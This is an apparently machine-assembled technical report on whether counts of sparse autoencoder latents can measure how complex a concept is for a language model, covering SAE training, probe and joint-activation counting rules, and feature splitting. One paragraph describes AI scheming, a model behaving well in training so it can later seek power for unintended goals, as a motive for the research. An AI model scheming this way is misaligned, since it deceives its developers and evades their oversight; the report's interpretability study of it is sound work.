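# Sparse autoencoder feature counts as a measure of concept complexity

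## What a sparse autoencoder is and why its features might be counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few entries from a long list, or dictionary, which it learns during training. Many entries have a meaning that people can recognise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built such dictionaries for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found an entry that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another for brain science, and others for lying and power-seeking. Counting the entries that a concept involves might therefore measure how complex it is for the model. A concept that involves two entries would be simple, and one that involves two hundred would be complex. But the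 count might depend mostly on the dictionary, whose length a researcher chose before training.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. SAE research assumes that the properties a model detects in its input correspond to directions in that space. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this example as one of its starting points.

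On this view, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each property present, each scaled by how strongly that property is present. Suppose a model with only two dimensions uses the direction (1, 0) for "French text" and (0, 1) for "mentions a dog". A French sentence about a dog then gets the vector (1, 1), and a later layer can recover each property separately because the two directions are perpendicular.

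Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third property would have to overlap with the others. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in a single number. The number is +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A rule that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000, and the rule recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The rule has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout recovers only half the variance, however rare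 the features are.

Small trained networks do learn arrangements of this sort. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have far more room. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

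If it does carry over, single neurons are the wrong thing to count, since one neuron will respond to several unrelated features. Older methods such as principal component analysis would also fail, because they return at most as many directions as the activation space has dimensions, and there would be more features than dimensions.

### How the autoencoder builds its dictionary

An SAE produces such a list with two simple maps. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and the decoder are

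$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the studied model, the $W$ terms are matrices of learned weights, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent*. It has an activation value, which is one number in $z$, and a direction, which is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation value. Training minimises

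$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activation values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Researchers usually fix the length of every latent's direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

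The penalty favors some descriptions of an activation vector over others that reconstruct it equally well, as a small case shows. Take three latents in a two-dimensional space, with directions of length 1 that stand 120° apart, and let the encoder use those same directions. Suppose the activation vector is twice the first direction. The encoder computes the values 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. But the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three activation values doesn't change the reconstruction. The values (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) therefore also reconstruct the vector exactly. The penalties for the three descriptions are $2\lambda$, $5\lambda$ and $32\lambda$ respectively, so training favors the one with a single active latent. Because the training objective rewards a low number of active latents, that number can't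 be taken directly as a fact about the model under study.

The penalty above is meant to limit the number of active latents, but it acts on their size, so it also pushes all the activation values towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a Top-K SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone, so there is no penalty to tune. A third design, JumpReLU, gives every latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a public collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, partly because it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Under Top-K that number is the same for a comma as for a word dense with meaning, so one latent can become active only if another becomes inactive.

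Two numbers describe the result. *Dictionary size*, or width, is the total number of latents. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one input, in practice one token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert z(x) \rVert_0 .$$

The researcher controls both width and L0. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same layer of the same model, and in all three fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released a collection for Gemma 3 with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. L0 is the number of latents active on one token, whereas a feature count, as used here, is the number of latents that belong to one concept over many examples of it.

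### Latents, features and concepts

Early papers used "feature" both for the entries in an SAE's dictionary and for whatever the studied model represents. Lieberum and colleagues separated the two and reserved "latent" for the dictionary entry. The older usage persists in some papers. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as one of the numbers that represent an input, which in an SAE means a latent's activation. This report follows the stricter convention from here on. A *latent* is an entry in the dictionary, a *feature* is a property that the studied model itself represents, and a *concept* is a property that people name and specify with examples that have it and examples that lack it. The report keeps the customary name "feature count" for a count of latents.

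The three sometimes seem to match, but the match can be inexact. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the 34-million dictionary are almost all on references to the bridge, but its weaker activations also occur on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. In the 1-million dictionary, a latent for popular tourist attractions responds to the Golden Gate Bridge as well as to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Anyone who asks which latents belong to the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" has to decide whether cases like these count.

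A latent can also fail to match any feature of the model. The clearest sign is how many latents are inactive. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. A readable meaning is also weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 30 million learned entries across their collection but add that many of them probably overlap, so the total should not be read as the number of features in Gemma 2.

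Features need not be concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand, but decided against it because a model that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. Ordinary language models provide examples too. Some of their latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, which is far too often for most everyday topics. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) traces some of these latents to a token's position in the text and others to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

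Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared latents with human categories directly in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They took words from classic psychology experiments, such as names of birds, ran them through the small language model Gemma 3 270M, and scored two words as similar when they activated many of the same latents. Groupings based on these scores matched human categories no better than groupings based on the raw activations. For most categories, the scores also had almost no correlation with how typical people find each member (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). So the latents that a word activates are a poor guide to how people categorize it, even where single latents have a clear meaning.

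### The count as a measure of complexity

The proposal to test is that if an SAE's dictionary lists the units in which a model represents its input, then the number of units needed to represent a concept measures how complex the concept is *for that model*. This measure is attractive because it is specific to the model. The length of an English definition depends on which words English has, and a model may well have a single unit for something that takes people a paragraph to explain, or many units for something people can explain in a few words.

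Some work already counts the latents for each concept, but for other purposes. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, looks for which latents to edit in order to add or remove an object in an image generator's output. For each object, the method finds the smallest set of top-ranked latents from which a simple classifier can still distinguish image regions with the object from regions without it. The size of that set is a feature count. Baker uses it to choose what to edit, so treating it as a complexity score would be a further step.

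People who study scheming have a particular reason to want feature counts to work as a measure of complexity. An AI system schemes if it behaves well during training so that it can later gain power to pursue goals its developers did not intend. One argument for expecting scheming is that training favours simple goals, and many goals that would motivate scheming are simpler than the intended one. This argument depends on comparing how simple goals are, but it includes no way to measure that. A count of latents might provide one. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can know about lies without lying. Finding latents for a topic is therefore not enough to identify the latents of a goal.

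Even for ordinary concepts, turning a count into a complexity score requires three assumptions, one of which is that there is a fixed set of units to count. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. Both pairs span the same plane, so either can describe the same activations. The concept "cat" takes one latent in a dictionary built on the first pair but two in a dictionary built on the second, where it is half the sum of the two mixtures. The count is therefore meaningful only if the SAE has found the right pair, and good reconstruction does not show that it has. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, but would reveal no structure.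 Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but wider ones do tend to replace a broad latent with several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting.

The assignment of latents to a concept must also not depend on the analyst. In Baker's method, the classifier has to reach 95% of the accuracy it would have with every latent available, and the search stops at 64 latents. Both numbers are reasonable choices, but a stricter accuracy target would generally give larger counts. The wording of the examples also affects which latents are assigned. If latents behaved like a checklist of properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and some more for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with about 200 nouns, putting up to five adjectives in front of each and looking only at the latents active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original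 latents switched off. Sufficiently wide SAEs did behave like a checklist on artificial data with known features, so the failure is not inherent to the method. But an analyst who collects examples of "shovel" and one who collects examples of "old yellow shovel" can end up with different latents for what both would call the same concept.

Finally, a plain count gives every unit equal weight. A penalty on the number of active latents does the same, adding exactly $\lambda$ to the loss for each latent active on a given token. But that penalty is part of the SAE's training and has no evident connection to how difficult a feature is for the studied model to learn or how much storage it needs. In toy models, where researchers can measure storage, features take up different amounts. A standard measure of a feature's share of the available dimensions is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself,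 1/2 for each member of an opposed pair, and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. Features of different importance can receive different shares within a single network, but a plain count would count each as one.

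## Procedures for counting the features of a concept

Counting a concept's latents requires a rule for deciding which latents belong to it. Researchers have developed several, mostly to evaluate SAEs or to find latents worth editing. Some rules count the latents that a simple classifier needs to recognise the concept, and others count the latents whose joint activation best identifies it. Other rules count every latent that is active on the concept's examples, or only those that researchers have to remove or amplify to change the model's behaviour. For the same concept in the same dictionary, one rule can give a count of 1 and another a count of 10.

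### Latents that a classifier needs

A *k-sparse probe* is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that uses only $k$ chosen latents. To get a count, an analyst supplies an SAE, examples of the concept, non-examples and a target score. The procedure ranks the latents by how strongly they respond to the concept. It then trains a probe on the top latent, on the top two and so on, and returns the smallest $k$ at which the probe reaches the target score.

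Baker's ESSI applies this procedure to patches of generated images. It ranks each latent by its share of the total activation in regions that show the object, minus its share in regions that show other objects. It then trains probes on 80% of the images to tell patches inside the object's outline from those outside it, and tests them on the other 20%. If no probe reaches the 95% target, the method returns the largest size allowed, so a count of 64 can mean that 64 latents were enough or too few. To save time, the method repeatedly halves the range of sizes it searches. This finds the smallest sufficient $k$ only if accuracy never falls as $k$ grows, which Baker states as an assumption.

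Accuracy is a risky target because it depends on how common the positive examples are. If an object covered only 5% of the patches, a probe that always predicted "outside" would be right 95% of the time. A single latent would then meet the target even if it carried no information about the object, and small objects would get low counts because of their size.

The choice of a 95% threshold matters more when scores rise gradually with $k$ than when they jump at some $k$ and then stay flat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on $k$ latents from Gemma 2 9B, with $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example above a random non-example, which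 doesn't depend on how common the examples are. The score rose with $k$ on almost all the tasks, fairly smoothly on most and with a jump at a particular $k$ on a few.

When the score rises smoothly with the number of latents, the count depends on the cut-off. Suppose the score with $k$ latents is $0.9 - 0.3/k$, so that it starts at 0.6 and approaches a full score of 0.9. A target of 90% of the full score gives a count of 4, a target of 95% gives 7, and a target of 99% gives 34. A rule based on the gain from each extra latent gives yet another count. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses such a rule to find which latents together detect a word's first letter. It counts an extra latent only if adding that latent improves the probe's score by more than 0.03, which would give a count of 3 on this curve.

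A low count can also come from a shortcut in the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. When they translated the text into French, the latent's score fell to 0.64. The count of one therefore applies to the English phrase, not to the concept of a living room. Another latent, which seemed to track text length, scored about 0.99 on three tasks meant to test news topics. They also concluded that recognising politicians among historical figures takes eight latents, but eight was the largest number they tried for that task.

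### Latents that are active together

A second kind of count uses no trained classifier. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and look for a group of latents that are all active at once on those inputs and no others. They measure the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of inputs selected by the group that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs that the group selects) and equals 1 only when both are perfect.

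The procedure scores every latent on its own and ranks them. For each $N$, it then selects the inputs on which the top $N$ latents are all active and computes F1 for that selection. The count, written $N^*$, is the smallest $N$ with the best score, up to a limit of 20 on real data. Because the method only adds latents in ranked order, it can overcount. On small artificial problems, Zhang and colleagues also tried every combination of latents and reached nearly the same best score with fewer of them.

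### Latents that are active on the examples

One procedure counts the latents that are active when the concept is present. It requires choosing how many of the examples a latent must be active on, and the two extreme choices, one example and all of them, rank concepts in opposite orders.

If a latent counts only when it is active on every example, adding examples can remove latents from the count but never add any. Since all mammals are animals, "animal" can't have more latents than "mammal", and a single photograph of one dog will have at least as many as either. If a latent counts when it is active on at least one example, the broader concept has at least as many latents as the narrower one. Both counts partly measure how varied the examples are.

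The strict version also tends to return nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of nested concepts on Gemma 2 2B, such as words that start with "st" and words that start with "s". For 96% of the pairs, no latent was active on every token of the broader concept unless it was also active on more than half of all tokens. They therefore used latents active on at least 70% of a concept's tokens. This looser version includes latents unrelated to the concept, such as those that track a token's position in the text. Comparing against non-examples would remove many of these but add another threshold.

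### Latents that someone has to remove or amplify

The counts so far are based on correlations between latents and examples. An intervention count is the number of latents that someone has to change before some behaviour changes. In one of their tests of SAEs by intervention, Karvonen and colleagues start with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. They set the latents most relevant to gender to zero and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising professions. The improvement is large only if those latents contain most of the information about gender.

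They repeat the test with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents, and report their main results for 20 because a person can practically inspect that many. They chose 20 for convenience, so it is not an estimate of how many latents represent gender. To turn the test into a count, an analyst would have to set a required improvement and find the smallest number of latents that achieves it. That number would probably depend on the dictionary, because for most SAE designs, removing a fixed number of latents worked less well in larger dictionaries, across a range of numbers removed.

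Removing and amplifying latents also give different counts. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few key latents can be enough to change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many. Completely removing a concept's influence requires setting every latent that represents it to zero.

An intervention count also depends on how strongly the latents are changed. To remove an object from an image, Baker's method can switch off the selected latents or push them in the opposite direction, with enough strength that a second classifier stops detecting the object in 95% of the patches where it was detectable. This classifier uses the raw activations, so it can also detect the object through latents that the method did not select. A strong push on a few latents can therefore make up for leaving others out, so the count means little without the strength used. The check also covers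 only one layer of the image generator, and later layers can restore the object.

### All of the latents or any of them

Much of the disagreement between these rules comes from how they combine latents. A joint-activation count requires every chosen latent to be active (a logical AND), but a concept split among several narrow latents is present whenever any one of them is active (a logical OR). Zhang and colleagues themselves define feature splitting in the second way, with narrower latents that barely overlap.

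Two artificial concepts show how much the counts can differ. The split concept has ten latents, each active on a different tenth of its examples and on no non-examples. The bounded concept has four latents, all active on every example and each inactive on a different quarter of the non-examples. In both cases, there are as many examples as non-examples, and no other latents exist. The model's behaviour depends on whether any of the ten latents is active in the first case, and on whether all four are active in the second.

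| Counting rule | Split concept | Bounded concept |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest probe with 95% of full accuracy | 9 | 4 |
| Best joint activation | 1 | 4 |
| Active on every example | 0 | 4 |
| Active on at least one example | 10 | 4 |
| Removals that suppress the behaviour on every example | 10 | 1 |
| Amplifications that produce it on any non-example | 1 | 4 |

For the split concept, no two latents are active together, so the best joint activation uses only one. That latent is active on a tenth of the examples and has an F1 of only 0.18. A probe does better because it can add up evidence from separate latents. Nine latents cover 90% of the examples, which gives the probe an accuracy of 95% over examples and non-examples combined.

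A joint-activation count of 1 can mean either that one latent matches the concept well or that the concept is split among so many latents that combining them fails. The F1 score distinguishes the two cases, so the count should always be reported with it.

### When joint activation can work

For ReLU SAEs, Zhang and colleagues prove when joint activation can pick out a concept exactly. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Let $C$ be the set of activation vectors for the concept's examples and $D$ the set for the non-examples. The *convex hull* of a set, written Conv, is the smallest region that contains the set and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

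One latent can separate the concept from everything else if and only if the two hulls don't meet:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing .$$

The bar adds a set's edge points, which makes no difference for a finite number of examples. If a flat boundary has all of $C$ on one side and all of $D$ on the other, each hull lies on its own side, so the hulls can't meet. If the hulls don't meet, a flat boundary halfway between their closest points separates them.

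Several latents together can separate the concept under a weaker condition:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing .$$

Each latent can now exclude different non-examples, so the non-examples may surround the concept as long as none of them lies inside its hull. No number of latents can exclude a non-example inside the hull, because every latent that is active on all of $C$ is also active throughout its hull.

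Points on a line illustrate both conditions. If the concept is at 0 and the non-examples are at −2 and 2, one boundary can't separate them, but requiring two latents to be active together can, with one active above −1 and the other below 1. If the concept is instead at −2 and 2 and the non-example is at 0, no group of jointly active ReLU latents can separate them, but a rule that accepts either of two latents can.

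A geometric fact about the studied model therefore underlies the count, namely how many flat boundaries it takes to enclose the concept. Even that number may depend on how much error the analyst accepts. If a concept fills a smoothly rounded region in $r$ dimensions, the theorem's upper limit on the error with $m$ latents shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving that limit takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and 16 times as many in nine. The theorems also assume that the boundaries can be placed freely, and they do not show that SAE training will find them.

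Top-K SAEs don't follow these conditions, because whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the others. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three latents whose values at a point $x$ on a line are 1, $x + 2$ and $-x + 2$, where the SAE keeps the two largest. At 0, the values are 1, 2 and 2, so the first latent is inactive. At −2 and at 2, one of the other values drops to 0 and the first latent becomes active. This latent is active at both ends of the line but not in the middle, which is impossible for any group of jointly active ReLU latents.

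### What trained dictionaries need

Zhang and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial data in which the concepts were eight separate clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent in one dictionary had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. Several latents are expected here because one boundary cannot separate a surrounded cluster. But in a dictionary with the same L0, a cluster at the edge also needed three latents to go from 0.475 to 0.996, although one boundary is enough to separate it and a single latent in another dictionary did so perfectly. The extra latents made up for poorly placed boundaries. Retraining with a different random seed could also substantially change the score of the best single latent.

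The same happened with real images. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes of photographs, represented by the vision model DINOv3, and sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars. The tench, a freshwater fish, was the easiest class to separate. A linear classifier, which draws a single flat boundary, made about one error in 100,000 on it. Yet in one ReLU dictionary the best single latent for tench scored 0.446, and it took five latents to reach 0.768. In a Top-K dictionary, one latent scored 0.98. When they trained the SAE without the tench photographs, that latent disappeared, and the best Top-K combination scored 0.80. The vision model was the same throughout, so the differences came entirely from the SAEs.

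Across both datasets, the best count depended strongly on L0. Among dictionaries of the same width, the rank correlation between L0 and the best count averaged 0.76 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the count always rose with L0. This follows partly from the AND rule. When few latents are active at a time, each tends to cover only part of a concept, so requiring two of them loses examples. When many are active, each covers too much, and it takes several to exclude the non-examples. (Why L0 changes what latents respond to is a matter for the section on sparsity.)

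Probe-based counts, by contrast, may well fall as L0 rises. In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes for the same number of latents, so reaching a fixed target score should take fewer latents. The models and data differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but it suggests that changing one training setting could raise a concept's count under one rule and lower it under another.

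Width had a weaker effect. Wider ReLU dictionaries tended to need fewer latents for a concept, with average rank correlations of −0.68 for the photographs and −0.40 for the reviews, though the second figure varied widely. A wider dictionary has more boundaries, so it is more likely to include a well-placed one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made almost no difference to the probes.

The design of the SAE mattered at least as much. Among ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score from several latents together. When Zhang and colleagues compared both designs, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single Top-K latent. Most of these concepts therefore look compound in the ReLU results alone, but look like single units in the Top-K results. The Top-K counts are not necessarily more accurate, because the region where a Top-K latent is active also depends on all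 the latents that can outrank it, and a count of one leaves those out.

### First letters in a language model

Zhang and colleagues also examined a language model, using 36 of the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B. They used the 26 possible first letters as concepts and tested them on about 169,000 tokens made up only of English letters. For each SAE and letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. This latent matched the letter even approximately in only 5% of the 936 combinations. Usually it was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens and many others, such as "getBean" and "listBox" for the letter b. Most of these latents seemed to respond to a letter near the start of the token. If an analyst counts one latent for "starts with b", that latent probably represents a slightly different concept.

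In five SAEs examined closely, requiring up to four other latents to be active along with the main one raised the average F1 by only 0.01 to 0.11. Joint activation worked better for concepts that are combinations. No single latent matched "starts with a space and a capital letter" well, but a pair did so in 36% of the SAEs. Some pairs had a clear meaning that neither latent had alone. For example, one latent responded to forms of the word "add" and another to verbs for arranging and sorting, and the tokens that activated both were verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. It is unclear whether such a pair is one unit or two.

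Counting the pieces of a split concept gave far larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that activated a letter's main latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents. They then counted the latents in dictionaries of about 65,000 that had at least half of their activating tokens in this set. The median count per letter was 117 in a ReLU SAE. In Top-K SAEs, it was 579 at an L0 of 40, 1,922 at 160 and 39,400 at 640. The 117 latents in the ReLU SAE covered only 60% of the original tokens.

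Absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some tokens, makes it even harder to decide what to count. In one Top-K dictionary, the main latent for "s" was inactive on 682 of the test tokens that start with s. A latent for the letter sequence "st" activated instead on 306 of them, but it also activated on words like "estanding", and only 56% of the tokens it activated on started with s. In a larger dictionary, each letter had about 79 latents that replaced its main latent on some tokens, and 26 of them accounted for half of the affected tokens. The count for a letter could therefore be 1, 27 or 80, depending on whether it includes only the main latent, those 26 as well, or all 79.

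A linear classifier that read Gemma 2 2B's activations directly, without an SAE, identified the first letter of 95.8% of the test tokens using one direction per letter. A first letter is therefore close to a one-boundary concept by the geometric measure. The counts in the hundreds and thousands reflect how each dictionary divides up the tokens, so none of these numbers shows that first letters are complicated for the model.

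## Dictionary size and feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. Their clearest case is base64, which encodes arbitrary data as a string of mostly letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

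Together, the three latents in the middle dictionary covered roughly the same text as the single latent in the smallest. One responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another to digits. The third, which was harder to interpret, responded to strings that encode readable text. The model uses at least one of these distinctions when it predicts the next token. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always joins neighboring digits, so a token made of digits is never followed by another one. The digit latent therefore raises the predicted probability of digits coming next much less than the letter latent does.

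Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar ones, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster with one or a few latents. If so, a concept's feature count should rise with dictionary size and then level off at the right number. But they also noticed that some latents in the larger dictionaries combined parts of several latents from the smaller ones, so feature splitting doesn't form a simple tree.

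The larger dictionaries had separate latents for the word "the" in mathematics, in physics and in many other contexts. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggested that the model may have only a feature for "the" and a feature for each context, and that the SAE learns the combinations because they lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. With two separate latents, the usual sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the vector equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$.

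The saving recurs whenever the two features occur together, so the total saving is largest for common combinations. An SAE can even represent these combinations instead of rare features. Till describes an SAE with three latents and three features to find, one of them rare. It may use its latents for the first feature alone, the second alone and the two together, and miss the rare one. Extra latents might then represent increasingly specific combinations, such as "the" in topology. If so, a concept's count could keep rising long after there were no new features left for the SAE to find.

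### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes to test whether SAEs find a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They mainly used eight SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents. L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold, so L0 doesn't indicate how finely a dictionary is divided.

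In *SAE stitching*, Leask and colleagues add the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information that the smaller SAE already captures. They call this a *reconstruction latent*, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

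Testing every combination would take too long, so they matched each latent in the larger SAE to the most similar direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 to the smaller SAE mostly reduced the error, while adding those above 0.7 mostly increased it.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel by this test and the other 879 resembled latents in the smaller, 768-latent dictionary. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on tokens where this latent was active than on other tokens, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE. A count from a small dictionary can therefore be too low because the dictionary lacks latents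 for part of the concept.

Reconstruction latents cause a different problem, because they change counts without adding much information. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of similar latents across two dictionaries and swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps almost always lowered the number of active latents. In some groups, one latent had split into two. In others, a latent in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, which suggests that it combined them. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could move step by step from the dictionary with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly, although the threshold between novel and reconstruction latents was 0.4 instead of 0.7.

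### Taking a latent apart

Leask and colleagues examined the combined latents by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. This *meta-SAE* represents each direction as a sum of a few entries from its own dictionary of 2,304 *meta-latents*. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included meta-latents for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R.

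Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, and replacing them with those latents did little harm. "Einstein" therefore counts as one unit in the large dictionary, but as about six units like those in the small one.

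Six isn't the correct count for "Einstein" either. Leask and colleagues limited how many meta-latents could be active, so the meta-SAE used an average of four per direction, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A different width or limit would presumably split "Einstein" into a different number of parts. So the experiment is more useful as evidence that a count of one can hide structure than as a way to find the true count.

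Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units. They were unsure whether such units exist, and noted that they had studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. That is sensible for someone who wants to find or edit a latent, but anyone measuring complexity has no separate task that could identify the right size. Accuracy at recognizing concepts offers little guidance either, because when they tested the best single latent on eight classification datasets, its accuracy rose with dictionary size on some and not on others.

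### Counting colors and shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate combined latents with an example that can also be used to test feature counts as a measure of complexity. A network represents objects that each have one of three colors and one of three shapes. A small SAE learns six latents, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger SAE learns nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct every object, but the larger one needs one active latent per object instead of two.

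The number of latents that a classifier needs to recognize each concept is then:

| Concept | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1 | 3 |
| "blue square" | 2 | 1 |

With the nine combined latents, recognizing "blue" takes three latents (blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles), because leaving one out would miss a third of the blue objects. Recognizing "blue square" takes only one. With the six separate latents, "blue" takes one latent and "blue square" takes two. The feature count therefore makes "blue" the more complex concept in the first dictionary and the simpler one in the second, though the network is the same. This means the count is not even an ordinal measure of complexity, which would only need to put concepts in the right order.

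Adjusting for dictionary size doesn't help. Dividing by the number of latents gives 3/9 and 1/9 in the second dictionary, so "blue" still scores as more complex. Any correction that applies one increasing function to all the counts in a dictionary has the same problem, because it preserves their order. A useful correction would have to account for how each concept was split.

The count of 3 also reflects the number of shapes, not anything about blue itself. If the objects came in ten shapes, "blue" would have a count of 10. An SAE might also combine some colors with shapes and keep other colors separate. If most objects were blue, it could gain the most sparsity by learning three blue combinations while keeping single latents for red, green and the three shapes. "Blue" would then have a count of 3 and "red" a count of 1, only because blue objects were more common.

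With the nine combined latents, the joint-activation count is 1 for both concepts. Only the F1 of 0.5 for "blue" shows that this concept is split.

### One concept in six dictionaries

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) measured how fast such a count can grow in practice. They wanted to find all the ways an image generator can vary a single concept, so they generated many images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a monster". For pairs of these images, they computed how the model's internal vector for the word "monster" would have to change to turn one image into the other. They trained an SAE on these changes to separate them into different kinds of variation. Because the SAE was trained on only one concept, every latent it uses belongs to that concept.

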